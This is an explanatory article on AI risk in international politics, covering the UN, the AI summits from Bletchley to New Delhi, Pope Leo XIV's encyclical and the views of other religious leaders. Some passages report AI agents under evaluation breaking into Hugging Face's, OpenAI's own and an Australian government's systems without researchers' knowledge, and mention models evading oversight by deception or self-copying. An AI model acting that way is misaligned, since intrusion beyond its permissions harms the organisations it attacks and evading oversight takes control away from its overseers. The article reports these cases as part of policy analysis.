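# AI risk as a global political issue: the United Nations, the Vatican and divided governments

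## What is AI risk, and which bodies can act on it across borders?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The harm may come from people who misuse AI systems, from accidents, from systems that nobody can reliably stop or correct, or from the effects of AI on work, power and truth. For a long time this was a specialist subject. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the United Nations (UN), Secretary-General António Guterres recalled that when he raised AI at the opening of the General Assembly in 2017, only two other world leaders used the term. UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026) reports that AI was one of the main topics at the same gathering in September 2026.

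Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, explain a laboratory procedure and operate a computer without supervision, so it can create several different kinds of danger.

### Four kinds of danger

Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose. The standard worry is biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the first AI summit, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. Their precautions are not evidence that an attack has occurred. The evidence on hacking is firmer, because criminals and groups with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

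Accidents happen when a system does something its operators did not intend. Most are mundane, such as invented facts or faulty code. In a more serious case in the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's new scientific panel concluded that the episode gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. The extreme case is loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues reserve for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fall short of that.

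Military use is a separate matter because the user is a government and the system may work as designed. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that in the recent fighting between India and Pakistan one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions against another. The United Nations' summary of that debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, also records his argument that AI shortens the time for decisions and so leaves less room for diplomacy. Asif spoke for one side in that conflict, but his argument about decision time does not depend on whose account of the fighting is right.

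Ordinary use of AI on a large scale can harm work, rights and the distribution of power, even without malicious intent or a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the evidence available before December 2025, but found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, including writing.

The evidence for these dangers varies in kind, and this drives much of the politics. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the incidents the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had recorded by August 2026 involve harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues rely more on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Some experts therefore think talk of catastrophe is overdone and draws attention away from discriminatory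 algorithms, deepfakes and market concentration, a view that appears in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of AI treaty law.

Officials who say "AI risk" often mean different items from this list. The United Nations summary of a Security Council debate, held on one afternoon in September 2025, gives several examples. Slovenia's president spoke of Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine as testing grounds for military technology. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister made a similar complaint, saying that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Russia's delegate cited an estimate that AI could take over nearly 40% of jobs. Yemen's vice-president was worried about terrorists. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke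 of the loss of human control. The American delegate said that ideological fixations endanger progress, and counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among them.

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against its use for censorship and repression, as ThePrint reported in *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. So governments can agree that AI is dangerous and still want incompatible things. A ban on autonomous weapons would not improve Somalia's access to computing power, and cheap access for everyone may make misuse easier.

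### Who can oblige whom

The UN General Assembly seats all 193 member states, with one vote each. Its resolutions to states are recommendations, so the one it adopted by consensus in 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI placed no legal duty on any government. The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN itself. It sets the budget, creates bodies and appoints people to them, and it used these powers to set up the scientific panel and the yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance.

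The Security Council can do much more, because its decisions bind every member state under the UN Charter. Once it finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. A substantive decision needs nine votes from its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The Council has occasionally used its authority to lay down general rules, most relevantly in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar rule about AI and biological weapons would be legally possible, but the United States and China, which dominate AI development, could each veto it. The Council's meetings on AI in July 2023, September 2025 and September 2026 were debates and created no obligations.

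The two UN organs also divide the subject between them. In September 2025 the Council discussed military AI, and the next day the Assembly held its own meeting and left it out, as the Arms Control Association notes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part) and the G20 (19 countries, the European Union and the African Union) have no founding treaty and cannot bind anyone. Their leaders meet and issue statements by consensus, which can still matter. For example, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and later summits endorsed it. The G20's advantage is that it includes China, India and Russia. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, intends to make AI aDominant focus of its year as chair, according to Hürriyet Daily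 News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and UNN reported that Britain would use the post to start work on global AI standards.

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is a non-member observer at the UN. It can speak in General Assembly debates and circulate documents, but it cannot vote or stand for election to UN bodies. It also has diplomatic relations with states and can join treaties in its own right, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It helped negotiate a treaty on AI but had not signed it by October 2026. Its main means of influence is teaching, including encyclicals, which are papal letters of high authority.

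That AI treaty shows how a binding agreement differs from a declaration, and how long it takes to get from one to the other. A declaration states what governments intend, and a government that ignores one breaks no law. A treaty creates legal duties, but only for states that ratify it, and only once enough states have done so. Ratification usually requires approval at home after the treaty is signed.

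The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI. It did so over two years with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It was not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the European Union does not count as a member state.

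Signing the AI convention has some legal effect. Portfolio points out that under the Vienna Convention, which governs treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. But even in full force, the AI convention would have no court and no power to punish. A conference of its parties would interpret the text and monitor how states apply it. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but excludes national defence.

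### Four summits and four declarations

Governments held much of their joint discussion of AI outside these bodies, at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023. Each summit produced a declaration but no treaty.

The November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was about safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the words "safe", "safety" or "risk" in each of its ten paragraphs. It names deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepts that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The participants were 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China but not Russia. They made modest promises to study the risks together, build national policies and support a network of researchers, and they imposed no obligations on companies.

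The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 produced two main texts, both of which appear in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement by ministers. China signed neither. Safety was now one of three goals, and the ministers' statement has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The safety section was more specific than anything at Bletchley. Ministers described models that could help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves. They also said they would work with companies to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, aiming to have proposals ready before the next summit.

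The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 does not include those thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), only one of the six numbered paragraphs deals with trust and safety. In its three sentences, the signatories praise the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise further work on "information integrity" and transparency. Most of the rest concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. According to a note to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), it covers only civil uses, as previous summits did, and so excludes military AI. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and the Vatican, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, as ThePrint reported. The British government objected that the text was too vague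 on global governance and did too little on national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation.

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the declaration from the February 2026 summit. They include the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, but not the Vatican. The text never uses the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. It comes closest to discussing safety in a short section on "secure and trusted AI", which recognises voluntary measures led by industry. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the change as a widening of focus from frontier risks and guardrails to development. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi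 Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the declaration came with a $200 billion boost.

The United States and China both signed the declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. The first accepted that catastrophe was possible, while the second did not mention risk. Each host chose its own theme, and many of the newcomers had other problems, so the change does not show that governments had stopped caring about safety. Bengio and colleagues estimated that probably fewer than one person in ten was using AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where exclusion may be the more pressing danger for governments. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made a related point in a foreword to their report, tying safety in the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. Still, the 2026 declaration contained less of a joint commitment on frontier AI than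 the 2023 one.

### Why 2026 was different

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control. But by that summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and then OpenAI's own systems without the researchers' knowledge, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait, milyen veszélyeket rejtenek* (2026). 444, a Hungarian outlet, also reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and that the company told the government months later by writing to a general email address. Several researchers at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, said publicly that AI models were a real threat to humanity. Before the General Assembly met in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for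 mandatory safety measures on advanced AI. UNN reported that the United States and China did not support the call. On September 23, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international safety standards.

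## What does the Vatican say about the dangers of AI, and does it have influence?

In September 2026 Pope Leo XIV told reporters that people should take seriously the fear that AI could destroy humanity. But most Vatican teaching on AI is about lesser dangers, such as weapons that pick their own targets, lost livelihoods, and a few companies deciding how everyone else's technology behaves. The Vatican wants international rules and independent oversight of developers. Many governments and companies have listened respectfully, but there is little sign so far that any of them have changed what they do because of it.

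### From the Rome Call to an encyclical

The Vatican held two conferences on the dangers of AI in 2019, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026). At one of them, Pope Francis warned that misinformation spread by AI could start a world war. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry, according to Crux's *On AI, Leo XIV wants the Church to listen and to speak* (2025). The signatories commit to principles such as transparency, impartiality and reliability, and reject AI whose only goal is profit or the gradual replacement of workers. Many others have signed since, including leaders of other religions, but the Rome Call is voluntary and has no means of enforcement.

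In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis went beyond voluntary ethics and asked states to adopt a binding international treaty on AI. That June he became the first pope to attend a G7 summit, where he asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told them. In their communiqué, the leaders referred to responsible military use of AI but did not take up the ban.

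In January 2025 two Vatican departments published a long note called *Antiqua et Nova* ("old and new"). It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. Much of the note covers AI's practical effects on schools, hospitals, work and war. It also applies the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which a higher authority should leave to lower ones whatever they can do properly themselves. AI would therefore be regulated at several levels of society. The passage on weapons raises the possibility of human extinction. It reports that some researchers see an "existential risk" in machines capable of large-scale destruction, and asks readers to take the danger seriously.

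Leo XIV was elected on 8 May 2025. Two days later he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with the condition of workers in the industrial revolution. Leo XIV said AI was part of another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Leo XIII had defended private property and argued for just wages, workers' associations and a state that protects the poor, but he did not ask anyone to stop building factories. A pope who follows his example will probably be concerned first with how AI's benefits and harms are distributed.

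### What Leo XIV wrote in "Magnifica Humanitas"

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. The Vatican had already addressed the subject in *Antiqua et Nova*. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the site ecumenism.net, identifies scope and authority as the encyclical's main advance over that text, which came from Vatican offices and lacked the full weight of papal social teaching.

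In paragraph 98 Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" more than "built". This is a fair account of the technology, and AI researchers often likewise say that models are grown. Engineers choose the design, the data and the goal of training, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, so someone inspecting a frontier model has no equivalent of a bridge's drawings to work from. They have to test its behaviour or try to make sense of the numbers. A company's confidence in its own AI model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most products.

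In paragraph 106, Leo asks for AI regulation by law and independent oversight. This goes well beyond the Rome Call, which relied on companies to keep their own promises. Independence matters because developers do much of the testing of frontier models themselves and have money at stake in the results.

The most original argument, in paragraph 107, concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system act on the intentions and values its developers want it to have. Leo objects that aligned AI is not enough if a few people choose its morality. Even if a company succeeded completely at alignment, so that its model never deceived anyone or escaped control, a small group would still have decided what the model treats as right, and hundreds of millions of people might then take advice from it. Anthropic, for example, already trains its Claude models on a written "constitution" that describes the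 character and values it wants them to have.

A developer could reply that somebody has to choose a model's values, and that setting them out in a published document is better than leaving them to the training data. I think that is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say.

 

The argument is also limited because it assumes that alignment works. If alignment fails, it matters much less whose morality the developers chose.

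Paragraph 108 deals with the ownership of data. Companies train their models largely on what other people have written, drawn and recorded, and keep most of the profit. In August, Leo returned to the question of who gains from AI, warning that it could become a form of "economic colonialism", as Gioino reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’* (2026). Somalia's president had used almost the same language in the Security Council a year earlier. On this subject, the pope is closer to the governments of poorer countries than to Western researchers who worry mainly about loss of control.

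The encyclical is best known for its demand to "disarm" AI. According to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), Leo said at the launch that conversations with people in the industry had led him to the word. Some were "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively govern. But he explains the term in paragraph 110, right after the passages on law, morality and data, and almost ninety paragraphs before his criteria for weapons. This placement suggests that he means more than a weapons ban, and that the term also covers the power of those who own AI.

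Paragraphs 197 to 200 contain the criteria and requirements for weapons. Leo summarised his position in a speech on 30 October, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. He said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human supervision. This requires more than having a person press the button. An officer with a few seconds to approve each target does not supervise effectively, and one who cannot see why the software chose a target is not informed. If Pakistan is right, as it argued in the Security Council, that AI shortens the time for decisions, armies will find these requirements harder to meet as their systems get faster.

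In paragraph 226 Leo calls the UN essential but in need of reform. This is the weakest part of his programme in practice, because he wants rules that apply everywhere, and the United States and China could each veto them in the Security Council.

### How much of this is about extinction?

These passages only touch on loss of control over general-purpose systems. Paragraph 98 gives a reason to worry about it, and the weapons section comes close to discussing it. Cyprus Mail quotes Leo as writing that such arms have advanced "practically beyond any human reach to govern them". But in paragraph 107 he sets the technical problem aside and asks who holds the power. Cyprus Mail's summary of the encyclical's warnings lists misinformation, conflict and a path to unending war.

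Most of the Vatican's early warnings about AI concerned war, misinformation and work, and it has a good claim to have been early on those subjects. Reuters also credits it with warning of an AI apocalypse years before American firms raised the alarm at the Security Council in September 2026. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, told Reuters that "this is not happening on day zero for the Holy See". The Vatican's warnings did come before the one at the Security Council, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023.

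### What Leo said in September and October 2026

Leo gave two speeches on consecutive days in September, just after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed the Security Council. The first, on 24 September, was to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, an advisory body that includes non-Catholics. According to Cyprus Mail, he said that AI had brought "new dangers to security and international peace" and asked leaders to "govern wisely". Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change* reports his more general argument that every technology reflects some idea of the human person and of society, so responsibility has to grow along with power. He then applied the same reasoning to climate change.

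The next day he gave his first speech to an international organisation, at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. According to Boursorama's *A l'Unesco, le pape appelle à la protection des jeunes* (2026), he told representatives of the 194 member states that AI systems can correlate data but cannot answer questions about the meaning of life. He also said that AI worsens the spread of false information where people share no ethical foundation. He asked governments to protect the young from exploitation and to preserve their freedom to think.

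Leo also warned UNESCO of a return of the "temptation of Babel", a reference to the biblical story of people who tried to build a tower to heaven. Aleteia's *À l'Unesco, Léon XIV défend la dignité de la vie humaine* (2026) reports that he saw this temptation in globalisation, neocolonialism and science pursued as a form of power, and that he urged his audience not to give up on multilateralism. In the official text, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), he bases the whole appeal on the dignity of every person as created in the image of God. He used the same premise to defend the dignity of the dying, shortly after France adopted a law on assisted dying. Governments can accept his conclusions about AI without accepting his premise, and many will have to, because they reject other conclusions he draws from it.

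Pope Leo spoke most clearly about extinction on 28 September, in answer to a journalist on the flight home. He called for dialogue and research to keep AI from ever becoming able to "destroy humanity", Arab News reports in *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom scenarios are not ‘fake news’*. President Trump had called such fears a hoax at the UN the week before. Without naming Trump, Leo said the experts' concerns were not "fake news". He also criticised Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for opposing limits and regulation. But he said in the same conversation that he was not in "panic mode" and that he sleeps at night, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo calls for AI safeguards*.

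A month later the Vatican gave a platform to the people most worried that AI could cause human extinction. The Pontifical Academy for Life held a meeting on 30 October with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the meeting that leading developers are trying to create superhuman machines and admit a high chance that success would kill everyone on Earth. The participants also met the commission on AI that Leo had created in May to coordinate the work of Vatican offices.

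In his own speech that day, Leo argued against legal personhood for machines because it would blur human responsibility and leave the victims of a bad decision facing an impersonal entity, Mediafax reports. He gave the examples of a person whom a system places on a target list or in a border-control database. He also encouraged states to act on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at their November talks in Geneva. The "most urgent" challenge, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*, was to find international institutions that can put known principles into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. Leo asked mainly for accountable institutions, though his audience feared extinction. A body able to examine and stop a dangerous project would serve both concerns.

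### Three channels of influence

The pope can make laws on AI only in Vatican City, which has had AI guidelines since January 2025. Elsewhere he relies on teaching, diplomacy and bringing people together.

Church teaching reaches politics mainly through bishops and lay Catholics. In August, Leo called AI "one of the defining questions of our age" in his address *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026). In the United States, the bishops' conference has set up a task force on AI. More than a dozen bishops went to Congress on 16 September to ask for safeguards such as the Kids Online Safety Act, according to The Dialog. The House had passed a version of the bill without the "duty of care" in the Senate's version, and the Senate adjourned until after the November elections without settling the matter. The bill is the most concrete sign of the Vatican's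 campaign in Congress, but it is a weak one, because legislators first introduced it in 2022, four years before the encyclical, and it concerns children's online safety rather than control of frontier AI.

Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change provides some evidence of how encyclicals affect public opinion. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), by Nan Li and colleagues, used surveys of Americans from before and after its release. It found no direct link between knowing about the encyclical and being more concerned about the climate, and conservative Catholics who felt torn between their party and their pope tended to rate the pope as less credible. A pope may have more influence on opinion about AI, because it does not yet follow party lines so closely. The Dialog notes that several Republican candidates have broken with Trump over data centres. But voters' unease has many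 causes, and nobody has isolated how much of it is due to the pope.

The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states, but not with China, so it lacks a formal channel to one of the two governments that matter most for frontier AI. It also uses the UN system to publicize its views. In July its chief diplomat, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, signed the *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) to the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The message introduced a video presentation of the encyclical. In September Parolin said that countries could not "go it alone" and called for common rules. However, the Holy See itself endorsed the Paris declaration but not the New Delhi one, and by October it had not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention.

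Politicians' reactions to the encyclical committed them to very little. Vice-President Vance, a Catholic, praised it, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum criticised it, while the administration they both serve continued to oppose binding international control. On 29 September, the day after Leo's remarks on the plane, Trump announced voluntary safety standards with technology executives, and an interview published two days later quoted him as refusing to "kill a thing based on phony threats". European Union officials said they shared the encyclical's outlook while the EU was easing its own AI rules. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

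### The company at the launch

The Vatican is strongest at bringing people together. Its talks with technology executives, the Minerva Dialogues, go back nearly a decade and have included people from Google and LinkedIn, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). The same report describes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, as one of the most anticipated speakers at the encyclical's launch.

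One objection to Olah's presence is that Anthropic sells frontier models and wants the public to trust it, so appearing beside the pope is very valuable to the company. The invitation could also look like approval of one firm over its competitors and make later criticism of that firm awkward. Leo answered that the Church has to talk to the people who build the technology. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he thanked Olah, accepted an invitation "to walk together", and called it a sign of hope that people with differences could listen to one another.

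The encyclical gives Leo some defence, because the objection in paragraph 107 applies directly to Anthropic's way of working. Still, he has treated the industry unevenly. He rebuked Huang, who opposes regulation, and shared a platform with Olah, whose company has asked for it. This is consistent with his own position on regulation, but it also means a company can gain goodwill at the Vatican by supporting rules that do not yet bind it.

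### The nuclear ban as a precedent

Benanti compares the Vatican's warnings about AI to the long papal campaign for nuclear disarmament, which ended in a treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Holy See had a vote in the negotiations, and it signed and ratified the treaty on the day it opened for signature. John Paul II had accepted nuclear deterrence in 1982 as a step toward disarmament, but Francis hardened Church teaching by condemning even the possession of nuclear weapons.

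The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The United States, Britain and France immediately said they never intended to. The treaty therefore binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. It has given campaigners a legal standard to cite, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make the weapons. But China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017. An AI treaty without the United States and China could easily fail to restrain them in the same way.

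Moral pressure may have more effect on AI, because private companies build the most capable systems, and their staff, customers and investors can object in ways that the staff of a missile base cannot. Benanti's other comparison, between AI-powered drones and landmines, is also more hopeful. The Holy See and more than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the trade in mines almost stopped, and for years many governments outside the treaty avoided using them. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because they feared an attack from Russia.

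## How do other religious leaders see AI risk?

Religious leaders outside the Catholic Church mostly share the pope's worry that AI will diminish people, but they differ on what to do about it. Most ask believers to use AI wisely, and some ask governments to regulate it. A smaller group, mainly American, wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) until it is safe. Many also welcome AI, and one group of evangelicals told President Trump that the United States must win the race to develop it.

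### What signing the Rome Call involves

The Rome Call, the Vatican's voluntary code of 2020, has probably been signed by representatives of more religions than any other text on AI. According to IBM, representatives of the Abrahamic religions (Judaism, Christianity and Islam) signed it at the Vatican in 2023, and representatives of many Eastern religions signed it at Hiroshima in July 2024. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the Hiroshima meeting with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven religions and sixteen new signatories at the meeting, and lists Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith among the Eastern religions.

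The text contains very little theology, which is why so many religions could sign it. Francesca Rossi of IBM said its approach was "human-centric" and did not reflect one religion's point of view, according to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*.

Signing commits a religious leader to little. The full text, which appears in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Nearly all of them are instructions for people who design or run AI systems. The sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. They also say that law will be indispensable "in some cases", and they encourage new regulation of technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition. They are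 concerned about discrimination, exclusion and the replacement of workers, and the text does not mention weapons or loss of control.

At Hiroshima, Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's adviser on AI, introduced an addendum on governing generative AI, according to InDepthNews' *Religious leaders, academic experts and tech leaders discuss AI ethics for peace*. The organisers also issued a Hiroshima Appeal, in which they called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

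### American evangelicals and the race to build AI

On 21 May 2025 a group of evangelicals and other Christians wrote to Trump about AI. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), calls him the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and says of competition, "There is no alternative. We must win." But the signatories opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and supported AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems. They cited predictions of mass unemployment and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI might end the world.

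They made the comparatively modest suggestion that Trump convene an advisory council, including people of faith, on what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not ask for a law or a treaty, or say what the president should do if an American company built the kind of machine they feared.

The two lead signatories of the evangelical letter to Trump had reason to expect him to listen. Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a Hispanic evangelical network, spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration, and that Johnnie Moore served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed.

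The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, had taken a position two years earlier. Its June 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, warned of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and of companies that put profit before human dignity. It asked government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use AI with the utmost care. The resolution closes with a confession that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way". That belief gives Baptists who hold it some reason to doubt that AI could end the world first, although the delegates did not draw that conclusion.

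Southern Baptists have since paid more attention to AI inside the church than to AI policy. None of the eleven resolutions in the convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about AI. The closest one said that online participation cannot replace a congregation that meets in person. In the same month, the heads of the denomination's six seminaries supported Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which advises pastors to be open about their use of AI, to keep church members' private information out of it, and never to let it replace counselling or personal mentoring.

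Evangelicals have sometimes opposed the president's allies on legislation. In June 2025 Congress was considering a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. The National Association of Evangelicals joined the appeal and argued in *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* that states as well as the federal government have to protect citizens from harm. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. State officials from both parties had also campaigned against it, so it is unclear how much the churches contributed to the result.

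### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The most restrictive demand that religious leaders have backed is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. A short preamble lists the dangers, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. More than 700 people had signed by the launch on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

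*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names three religious signatories: Moore, Benanti and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a draft survey of religious views for the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports that Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders also supported the call for a prohibition, but does not name them.

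Moore had urged Trump to win the AI race only five months before. The two positions are compatible if the race is for useful tools and nobody builds superintelligence. But several leading companies say that superintelligence is their goal, and a prohibition that only Americans obeyed would leave others free to build it. Moore's position therefore seems to require an agreement with China, which the letter to Trump never mentions.

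Also on 22 October, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a separate statement at a summit in Rome. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Moore and Kim among the signatories, along with Rabbi David Bashevkin and the Israeli scholar Micah Goodman. They raised broader concerns, asking for independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children, and saying that people must "refuse to idolize or worship AI". They also drew a "moral red line" at superintelligence until it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public", which is very close to the Future of Life Institute's test.

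The Future of Life Institute has put a lot of work into bringing religious leaders into this debate. It hosts the evangelical letter on its website. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* describes a meeting of Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders that the institute co-organised in Abuja in 2024, and another in Nairobi in 2025 where its staff briefed 25 African bishops and archbishops. The institute says it also supports a project in India that aims to produce a consensus statement on AI from Hinduism and Indian spirituality. William Jones, the employee who runs this programme, is one of the three lead writers of Richardson's survey.

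Religious support for a prohibition is weak evidence of what these leaders would have said without the institute's encouragement. That encouragement doesn't make the signatures insincere. Kim and Moore each gave their own reasons, and campaigners on every subject look for allies in churches.

### Anglicans and the World Council of Churches

Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, sits in the House of Lords, which gives her a more direct route into politics than most clergy have. According to the Anglican Centre in Rome's *Anglican responses to Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), she led a debate on AI in the Lords on 5 June 2026, eleven days after Pope Leo published his encyclical, and cited the encyclical. In *Archbishop of Canterbury's House of Lords debate on the human impact* (Mullally, 2026), she starts from the same belief as the pope, that God created every person in his own image.

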